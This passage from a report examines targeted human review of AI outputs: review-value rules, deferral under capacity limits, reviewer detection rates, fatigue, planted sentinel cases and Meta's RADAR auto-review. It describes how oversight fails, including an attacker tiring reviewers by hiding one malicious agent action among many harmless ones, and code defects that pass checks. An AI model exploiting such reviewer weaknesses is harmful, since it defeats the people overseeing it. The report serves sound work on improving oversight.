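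Ranking by review value or boundary regret requires an estimate of how much review would help, which is harder to obtain than an estimate of risk. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) studies the same choice in medicine and social policy, where programmes can target the people at highest risk or those likely to benefit most. It uses data from five randomised trials of grants for very poor families, job training, a remedy for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes.

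Targeting by benefit beat targeting by risk in all five trials when the ranking used information from people's actual outcomes, which no programme has in advance. When the ranking used only information available beforehand, targeting by benefit was clearly better in just one trial, which studied class sizes. Sharma and Wilder conclude that most of the trials had too little data, or the wrong kind, to predict who would benefit.

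An organisation with few records of past reviews can often judge the possible harm from the output itself, for example from the amount of a payment, and estimate the review time from the output's length. For the chance that review helps, using one rough value for each type of output is probably safer than making a separate prediction for every output.

### Reviewing part of a case

A reviewer needn't judge every part of a long document. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, including originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scored all ten, and a rule chose a few for human judgment. In the simplest version of the rule,

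value of asking about an aspect = (effect on the final score)² × (variance in human judgment that the AI's scores can't predict)

A human judgment helps only through the part of it that the AI's scores can't predict. If a model marks every paper two points too high for clarity, the operator can subtract two points without a human's help. If it gives nearly every paper the same mark for originality, a human judgment adds much more. This is why choosing the aspects with the largest expected disagreement between AI and human worked badly. With two aspects, this method's average error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the rule's.

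Tan and colleagues used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and tried to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a 10-point scale. The average error was about 0.70 points using only GPT-5-mini's scores, 0.481 using human judgments on all ten aspects of a paper, and 0.475 using the AI's scores plus human judgments on three aspects. With two other models, the error using three aspects was within 0.013 of the error using human judgments on all ten. The selection rule chose claims and evidence, originality, and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of those three would have worked equally well.

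The human judgments were aspect scores that a language model extracted from published reviews. The same reviews supplied the final scores, which makes the prediction easier than it would be in practice. In a stricter test, which used one reviewer's judgments to help predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still provided 88.7–94.5% of the improvement that all ten did. The saving in labour is less certain, because a reviewer has to read the paper even to score three aspects.

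The rule never selected ethics, which only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews discussed. A factor that rarely varies contributes little to average accuracy, even if it is decisive in a few cases. Tan and colleagues recommend a list of protected factors, such as ethics, safety and legal compliance, that a human always checks. Adding ethics to the list required one extra question per paper and hardly changed accuracy.

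### Learning to defer with limited reviewers

In some systems, a person takes over the decision instead of checking the AI's answer. Older methods handed over a case whenever the model's confidence was low. A newer approach, learning to defer, also estimates how likely the person is to be right. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that when a person can take only a fixed share of cases, they should get the ones where human accuracy exceeds the AI's by the most.

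This order can differ from that of a failure score. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being right on one case and a person has 55%, while on another case the figures are 80% and 99%. The first case has the higher failure score, but handing over the second raises the chance of a correct decision by 19 percentage points instead of 5. The gain can be written as

human accuracy − AI accuracy = p × (chance the person is right when the AI is wrong) − (1 − p) × (chance the person is wrong when the AI is right)

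The last term is the harm done when reviewers overrule correct answers. The review-value formula leaves this term out and so overstates the benefit of review where false alarms are common.

Workload limits also mean that the operator can't assign each case separately. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that a case-by-case rule sends all the work to one expert if that expert is best at everything. Their system estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once so that nobody exceeds a daily limit. On simulated bank-account applications, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The nine fraud analysts were also simulated, so the test is weak evidence of how well anyone could predict real analysts' errors. *Fatigue-Aware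 Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) extends the approach to reviewers whose accuracy falls as their workload grows.

### Outputs that arrive one at a time

When outputs can't wait for a full day's ranking, the operator needs to set a cutoff in advance. One possible starting point is the review value that 5% of earlier outputs exceeded. In the running example, about 500 answers a day would exceed this cutoff. If the answers vary independently, the number would fall between about 457 and 543 on 19 days out of 20. A new model or an unusual set of requests could push it well outside that range.

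*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) describes a fixed cutoff for reviewing the edits that users suggest to one another's posts on a question-and-answer site. Edits whose predicted chance of rejection is above the cutoff go to reviewers at once, and the site may accept the rest automatically after a waiting period. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise fixed cutoffs on social media because the numbers of posts and available moderators change over time.

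A better cutoff depends on how busy the reviewers are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derived the best rule for a review queue with limited space. The system sends an answer to an expert only if the expected harm from an error exceeds the burden of adding one more case to the queue. That burden includes the expert's time and the extra delay for other cases, so the cutoff changes with the backlog and the time remaining. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account helped when cases piled up but made no difference when experts finished each case before the next arrived. The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it, so Saketos and colleagues treat each confidence level as unreliable until reviews show otherwise.

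Wu and colleagues use a simpler method, a running count of each person's recent work. For someone who can take 5% of cases, the count rises by 0.95 with each case they receive and falls by 0.05 with each case that goes elsewhere, but never drops below zero. Before assigning the next case, the system subtracts a multiple of this count from the person's estimated accuracy. After a burst of reviews, the person receives only cases with a large expected gain until the count falls.

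Moving the cutoff keeps the queue under control, but it can reduce scrutiny when failures are most common. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the lowest failure probability that justifies a review:

minimum failure probability = cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

Each review delays other work, and that delay increases as the queue grows, so the cutoff (the chance of error above which a draft is reviewed) rises too. In one worked example, a shift towards riskier drafts lengthened the queue and raised the cutoff from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers would then skip a draft with a 25% chance of error that they would have checked on an ordinary day. To keep the usual cutoff, an operator would need to bring in more reviewers or slow the flow of AI outputs.

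## Do reviewers catch the errors sent to them?

So far the running example has assumed perfect reviewers. In practice the *detection rate*, the chance that a reviewer who sees a failure recognises it, is usually below 100%. Reviewers can catch a failure only if the selection rule sends it to them, so

failures caught = all failures × capture rate × detection rate

In the running example, reviewers check the 500 answers with the highest scores, which include 100 of the 200 daily failures. If reviewers detect 60% of the failures they see, they catch 200 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 60, and users receive 140 wrong answers instead of the 100 they would receive with perfect detection.

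| Selection rule | Failures reviewers see | Failures they catch | Failures they approve | Failures nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 answers at random | about 10 | about 6 | about 4 | about 190 |
| 400 highest scores | 90 | 54 | 36 | 110 |
| 500 highest scores | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Users may trust the 40 failures that reviewers approve more than the 100 that nobody checked. The misses also distort the organisation's records, which show failures in 12% of the pile when the true figure is 20%. Reviewers would report the same 12% if the pile held only 60 failures and they caught every one, so the organisation can't work out the detection rate from ordinary review results. A predictor trained on those results would also learn to treat the 40 missed failures as sound work.

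### Errors that look correct

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

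Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a single detection rate can be far off for a particular kind of failure. Skill also seemed to matter, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Most participants rated themselves intermediate programmers, so professional reviewers might do better.

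Reviewers' confidence ratings would not have revealed the misses. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

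In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks, which might have made people more careful afterwards. When a silent defect came in the next task, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

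Better displays may speed up review without improving detection. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants given a detailed log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Reviewers could still use the time saved to do more reviews.

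### Errors that are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in the breast-screening service of a US hospital by adding 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer.

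The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer wasn't the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't easily explain the extra misses, because it should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

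Laboratory experiments that varied only the frequency of targets support their interpretation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated how well searchers could tell targets from other items (sensitivity) from how much evidence they needed before reporting a target (the criterion). When targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average.

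This could give targeted review a second advantage. In the running example, 20% of the 500 highest-scoring answers are wrong, compared with 2% of a random selection, so reviewers may recognise a larger share of the failures in the targeted pile. If they caught 60% of failures there but only 45% in random audits, they would find 4 or 5 of the 10 failures in a random sample of 500. Multiplying by 20 would then give an estimate of about 90 wrong answers a day, when the true number is 200. However, the experiments all involve visual search, so the size of this effect is uncertain for people who read text or code.

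### Deference to the machine

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer may accept it even when the evidence points the other way. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that hopes for medical AI depend on the rarely examined assumption that a model's accuracy transfers to the clinician using it.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped to classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Without prompting, just 12.5% of them mentioned the decline, and a direct question brought the share to no more than 37.5%.

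In the last block the AI was always wrong, so physicians could be right only by rejecting its answer. Their 58% accuracy in that block is therefore also a detection rate, close to the 60% assumed in the running example. Neely doesn't report how well the same physicians classify heart sounds without AI, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors came from deference. The last block also used deliberately mismatched sounds and images, which may have made the task harder.

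One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing that designers often propose to reduce deference. It did not improve performance. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. Still, the results give little reason to expect reviewers to notice unprompted that a model has deteriorated.

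### Fatigue and the limits of escalation

Many agent systems pause risky actions, such as deleting files, until a person approves them. Sending an action to a person in this way is called escalation. If reviewers tire, escalating more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with 125 proposed agent actions and a simulated reviewer. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated every action at or above a threshold. The simulated reviewer's detection rate at the ℓth review was

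detection rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
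|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more than the best share of actions mainly adds ones with low risk scores. Reviewing them uses up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous actions later in the stream.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and the simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers with rest. The simulation shows that more escalation can reduce safety if reviewers tire this way, but not how quickly real reviewers tire. Turan proposes a human study to measure this and believes it would produce the first measured fatigue curve for reviewing agent actions. Short experiments may not reveal fatigue, however. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51%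 in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done.

The figures of 64% and 72% also reflect an unusual set of actions. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or blocking. The best share to escalate could be far lower in a queue where only 2% of outputs fail.

An operator who knows the reviewers' detection rate at two workloads can test whether extra reviews are worthwhile without assuming a fatigue curve. In the running example, going from 400 to 500 reviews raises the number of failures that reviewers see from 90 to 100. If the same staff do the extra work and their detection rate falls to 60%, they catch 60 failures. They would have caught more with 400 reviews if their detection rate at that workload was above 60 / 90, or about 67%.

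An attacker could also deliberately tire reviewers by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that escalated 26% of routine actions blocked the malicious action until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones.

Some apparent misses may be disagreements about what counts as dangerous. Turan had three simulated reviewers, played by language models with contrasting personas, label the same actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The kappa partly reflects the assigned personas, so it is weak evidence of how often human reviewers would disagree.

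### What tax examiners miss

Tax audits provide evidence on how much trained reviewers miss when they examine a case in depth. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS's random audits for individual income tax in 2014–2016 implied $145 billion a year in underreported tax. After the IRS corrected for what examiners had missed, the estimate rose to $278 billion. If the correction is right, examiners detected about 52% of the total. For sole proprietors' income, which often no third party can confirm, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion, which implies a detection rate of about 43%.

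The correction, called detection controlled estimation, compares examiners. If some examiners consistently find more unreported income than others on similar returns, the others probably missed some. The IRS estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found for each type of income and increases the total accordingly. According to GAO's *Tax Gap*, each examiner generally needs to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income for the method to work.

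The same idea applies to the running example. Suppose two reviewers split the 500 highest-scoring answers at random, so that each receives about 50 failures. One finds 40 and the other finds 20, or 60 in total. Since the two piles should be similar, the operator can infer that the second also held about 40 failures and raise the estimate to 80. The true number is 100. The correction accounts for the weaker reviewer's additional misses but not for failures that the better reviewer would also miss.

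IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether their estimate is too high or too low. It will be too low if every examiner misses certain kinds of underreporting. In a pilot, two groups of examiners independently screened returns with income above $30 million. The specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues from the examiners who carry out the random audits, which gives some reason for concern about such misses. The estimate could also be too high, because an examiner who wrongly finds unreported income can look better at finding it, and the correction then adjusts other results towards the mistake.

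The IRS can't easily check the correction because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice, but an organisation that reviews AI outputs can give the same answer to two people without telling them it is doing so. According to GAO, the IRS reported in July 2025 that it was developing a new method with an outside group and planned to use it in estimates due in summer 2026. Those estimates were late, and the projections for 2022 are still based on audits from 2014–2016, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

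### Planted test cases

An organisation can measure the detection rate by planting outputs it knows are wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this for people who oversee agents, because missed test cases are direct evidence that the overseers' judgment has worsened. The mammogram experiment used the same method, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case during normal work. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make such tests routine.

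In the running example, the operator might plant 20 wrong answers among the 500 answers reviewed each day. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100 planted over five days, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Each day, the planted answers would displace the 20 lowest-ranked real answers, of which only about two would be failures. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The operator must also remove any planted errors that reviewers approve, so that they don't reach users.

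Planted cases can also give reviewers a reason to stay careful. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses what happens when an organisation can't see how hard reviewers work and pays them for accurate results. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for every answer that is correct after review. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything earns the bonus 98% of the time, and checking perfectly adds only 2 percentage points. If the reviewer would want $1 for the effort of checking an answer, the bonus must exceed $50 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.2%, it must exceed $500.

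Yin and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule based only on observed accuracy, including random spot checks and rules that reward agreement with other reviewers. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the payment needed to sustain any fixed level of effort grows without limit. Targeted review eases the problem because the reviewer's incentive depends on the error rate among the answers they review. For the 500 highest-scoring answers, 20% of which are wrong, the bonus in this example would only need to exceed $5.

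Their remedy is to make the AI show a wrong answer in a known fraction of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks, and to pay a bonus when the reviewer corrects it. The reviewer can't tell which tasks are sentinels without checking the answer, so the bonus rewards care on every task. In their simplest model, effort e runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of correcting an error, and its cost to the reviewer is e²/2. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels with a bonus b, the reviewer gains on average

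ρ × b × e − e²/2

which is largest when e = ρ × b. With sentinels in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 12, in the same units as the cost of effort, the reviewer would correct 60% of errors. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the incentive survives as the AI improves. For the scheme to work, reviewers must know that sentinel tasks exist and roughly how common they are.

An operator can create sentinel tasks by altering correct answers or by reusing mistakes that earlier reviewers corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in quantity but may look artificial. Reused mistakes are more realistic, but the supply is limited to those reviewers have already caught. In tests on survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues' scheme cost about 70–80% less than other methods for equally precise estimates. The reviewers in these tests were simulated and followed the model's assumptions,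 so the savings don't show how real reviewers would respond.

Evidence from visual search is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling searchers after each case whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

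Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case made people even less willing to report rare targets, probably because it kept reminding them that most cases contained no target. An operator might therefore do better to give reviewers feedback on planted errors than to confirm every correct approval.

### Extra attention for risky code at Meta

Meta ran a randomised trial of extra review for the code changes that its risk score ranked in the top 5%. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports on 15,794 such changes over five weeks. About half went through normal review. For the rest, the system assigned an additional reviewer who knew the relevant code. It also warned the change's author if they tried to merge it without resolving the risk, but they could proceed by giving a reason.

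| Outcome | Relative change with extra attention |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned by their authors | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| Time reviewers spent actively reading | +1.0% |
| Time from first publication to landing | +0.5% |
| Rejections by reviewers | no significant change |

The extra attention changed what code authors did and caused little delay. The trial measured only indirect signs of better review, so it is unknown whether the attention prevented incidents. The model that flagged a change also produces its final risk score, and an author could rewrite the code to lower that score without removing the fault. Some of the abandoned changes may have been sound.

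A trial of this size could easily have missed a drop in severe incidents anyway. In Meta's 2024 test of the score, slightly under 1% of the changes rated in the riskiest 5% caused a severe incident. At that rate, the trial would have included about 140 incidents, or 70 in each half. Extra review would have had to prevent about a third of the 70 in its half for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

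A second trial, on 5,372 changes in the riskiest 2.5%, tested a better way of choosing the additional reviewer. The recommended reviewers made 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes. Paraspatki and colleagues count both as improvements in engagement, but reviewers can accept more changes without catching more faults. Neither the share of changes abandoned nor the share that ended below the risk threshold changed significantly. Planting known faults in a few test changes, and blocking those changes from landing, would measure the reviewers' detection rate without waiting for enough real incidents.

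## What has targeted review achieved in practice?

Meta's trials of extra review covered the riskiest few per cent of code changes. The company also uses its risk score to find changes that can go live without any human review. This is the most detailed published case of an organisation using predicted failure scores to decide which AI work people check. The best evidence on whether targeting prevents harm comes from government inspections, where researchers could compare inspected sites with similar uninspected ones.

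### How code changes skip review at Meta

To avoid incidents, some teams at Meta stopped engineers from shipping code during periods such as the holiday shopping season. Meta first used the score to let low-risk changes through during these code freezes. Meta says that during one partner event in 2024, engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with "minimal production impact".

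Adams and colleagues describe RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which applies the same idea year-round. It puts each code change through a series of checks. Changes that pass every check can land without a person reading them first, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

The checks depend on where the change came from. Some changes come from fixed scripts that make the same edit in many files. Engineers approve the script once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. Others are bulk edits that a language model writes, so each one can differ. RACER, Meta's coding agent, writes a third group using "runbooks", which are prompts written in advance for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Human engineers write the rest.

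| Source of the change | Default risk threshold | AI reviewer reads each change | Condition on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | None | No | Engineers approve the script |
| AI-written bulk edit | Safest 20% | Yes | Engineers vet the set-up |
| Agent runbook | Safest 20% | Yes | Clean 60-day record and a daily cap |
| Agent runbook on an approved list | Safest 50% | Yes | Clean 60-day record and a daily cap |
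| Human engineer | Safest 5% | Yes | Suitable role and an on-call team |

Each part of the company can adjust these thresholds. One part has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that it relies on the AI reviewer alone.

A runbook's changes can skip review only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook caused no production incidents and engineers rarely rejected its changes or reverted them after they landed. The runbook must also have landed a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues don't disclose. The minimum matters because a runbook with few changes can have a clean record by luck. In Meta's 2024 test of the risk score, 0.17% of changes caused a severe incident. A runbook with that failure rate would have about a 60% chance of a spotless record after 300 changes, but only about a 3% chance after 2,000.

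Daily caps limit the damage if a runbook with a clean record goes wrong. They range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, and only runbooks that have proved safe get the higher limits. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes three kinds of code regardless of risk score: open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and code that needs additional reviewers.

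The AI reviewer then reads the change and rejects it if it finds a risk such as a logic error or a security flaw. An automated change that passes this review lands after its waiting period, while a human engineer's change can land immediately and be reviewed later. If the engineer's change also passes a stricter set of checks, nobody has to review it, though the author can still ask for a reviewer.

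### What RADAR's incident rates leave open

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, and it was handling up to 25,000 a day. Its median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close.

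Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third of the rate of other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth. But RADAR handles changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents however they are reviewed. The risk score alone could account for part of the difference. In Meta's 2024 test, the best model placed 88.5% of severe incidents in the riskier half of changes, so the safer half had about one eighth of the riskier half's incident rate. RADAR filters further by excluding sensitive code, runbooks with recent incidents and everything the AI reviewer rejects.

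Measuring the effect of skipping human review requires comparing the same low-risk changes with and without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that these changes would cause incidents at one hundredth of the usual rate if people reviewed them, and at one fiftieth if nobody did. Skipping review would then double the number of incidents from these changes, and Meta would still observe the same ratio of one fiftieth. Adams and colleagues accept that their figures are not causal estimates, because nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random.

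Both rates also use all changes reviewed by RADAR as the denominator, although 38% of those changes did not land through it. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that did land through RADAR, the ratios per landed change would be about 0.54 for reverts and 0.03 for incidents. Incidents would still be rare, but the advantage in reverts would be much smaller.

Adams and colleagues also claim that Meta widened RADAR's reach without making it less safe. Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. They give no approval rate from before Meta relaxed the threshold, and their safety ratios combine all 535,290 changes, so a later rise in incidents could be hidden.

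The most direct evidence about the missing human reviews is in a footnote. Experts examined every incident and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is reassuring, but the judgment was made in hindsight and covers only faults that became incidents. Adams and colleagues note that engineers sometimes fix a fault without anyone recording an incident.

The paper reports no random human audit of the changes that landed. Some changes by human engineers are reviewed later, but the paper doesn't give the results. Meta therefore learns about faults in unreviewed code mainly when they cause visible trouble. This leaves its safety record open to verification bias, the error that comes from measuring accuracy only on cases somebody had reason to check.

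Meta could settle the question with a trial that sends a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers. After the changes land, skilled engineers could read a random sample from each half and count the faults they find. This would work better than counting incidents, which would be too rare to rely on. If other changes cause severe incidents at the 0.17% rate of the 2024 test, one fiftieth of that rate would produce only about 18 incidents in 535,290 changes.

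RADAR's clearest achievement is saving reviewing time. It is unknown whether engineers spend that time on riskier changes, and Adams and colleagues leave the effect on the backlog to future work.

### Predicting injuries at US workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, has far too few inspectors for the workplaces it oversees. Together with its state partners, it inspects fewer than 1% of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA aimed many of these inspections at workplaces on a yearly list of those that had reported the highest injury rates two years earlier. Most local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their list, so OSHA's software chose at random which to inspect.

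Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used that random choice to measure the effect of inspections. Their sample contained 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, of which the software had assigned 6,977 to inspection. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those causing days away from work) over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Assignment alone reduced injuries by only about 4%, because inspectors never reached some of the assigned workplaces and later visited some of the unassigned ones.

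Johnson and colleagues then asked whether OSHA could have targeted its inspections better. They trained one machine-learning model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent. The first prediction is like a failure score, and the second is like an estimate of the value of review. They trained the models on a random half of the sample, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits.

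If OSHA had inspected the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries, it would have averted up to twice as many injuries as it did under its own selection rule. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have averted nearly as many. Johnson and colleagues estimate that either change would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. The Regulatory Review puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers.

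In a further test on the lists for 2007 to 2010, the order reversed. Workplaces with the most predicted injuries had 0.8 to 1.0 fewer serious injuries a year if OSHA assigned them to inspection, while those with the highest predicted benefit had 0.6 to 0.7 fewer. Johnson and colleagues have good evidence that both models beat OSHA's rule, but the margins of error overlap, so there is little evidence about which model is better. Sharma and Wilder had similar trouble predicting who would benefit from social programmes. An organisation with a good failure score may therefore lose little by starting with it, at least where reviews are about equally effective across its outputs.

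Part of the gain comes from predicting current danger instead of relying on old records. A workplace that had many injuries two years ago may since have fixed the problem. Meta's 60-day record for runbooks is more recent, but it can also be out of date, because a runbook can start to fail when the code around it changes.

The main weakness is that OSHA never used the new rules. The doubling is an estimate of what would have happened, based on workplaces that were already on a list of dangerous ones. The injury counts also come from employers, who might report fewer injuries after an inspection to avoid another. Johnson and colleagues checked for this by excluding every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, and the estimated benefit became slightly larger. They had no later injury data for 15% of the sample, but missing data was about as common among workplaces assigned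 to inspection as among the rest.

A new rule would also change who expects an inspection, and that could change behaviour. To test this, Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on an inspection list. Those just above were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next. Yet among workplaces that inspectors didn't visit, injuries were no lower just above the cutoff, and employers did not seem to underreport injuries to stay below it. But OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on the list, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so producers who know exactly how a selection rule works may respond differently.

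### Random and discretionary inspections in India

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to test how additional inspections would affect industrial pollution. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants became only slightly more compliant.

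The regulator concentrated its ordinary inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten visits a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. A random extra visit usually went to a plant that was not among the worst offenders. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as a normal one.

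Duflo and colleagues compared the two kinds of inspection by modeling how the regulator and the plants behave, using the experiment to estimate the model's key parameters. In simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

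The threefold figure depends on the model, because the experiment never replaced the regulator's chosen inspections with random ones. It added random visits to a programme that already concentrated on the worst plants, where any extra visit might achieve less. The comparison also counts only pollution. Random visits could have taught the regulator more about the plants it rarely saw, which might have improved its later choices.

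An experienced reviewer who chooses what to read in an AI review queue is the closest equivalent to the regulator using discretion. The Indian results suggest that such a reviewer can do much better than chance with imperfect information, but they don't show whether a score would do even better.

### An algorithm and tax inspectors in Senegal

Senegal's tax authority made that comparison. Until 2018 its inspectors chose every business they audited, using their own judgment and a few rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms that a colleague had recently audited. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the authority then let an algorithm choose some of the cases. For audits at a firm's premises, tax units chose half of the cases and the algorithm the other half. For desk audits, which inspectors do from the office, each inspector chose 45%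 of the cases, the algorithm chose 45%, and the remaining 10% were picked at random.

The algorithm was a simple formula that inspectors could understand. One set of indicators compared a firm's declarations with data from other sources, including customs records and government payments. Another set identified firms whose declarations were unusual for that type of firm. The formula combined these indicators into a risk score and ranked each firm against similar ones. Bachas and colleagues did not use machine learning, partly because the authority had few records of past audits to train a model on.

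*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that inspectors selected audits better than an algorithm did. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had selected it. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion than those the inspectors selected, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. A machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

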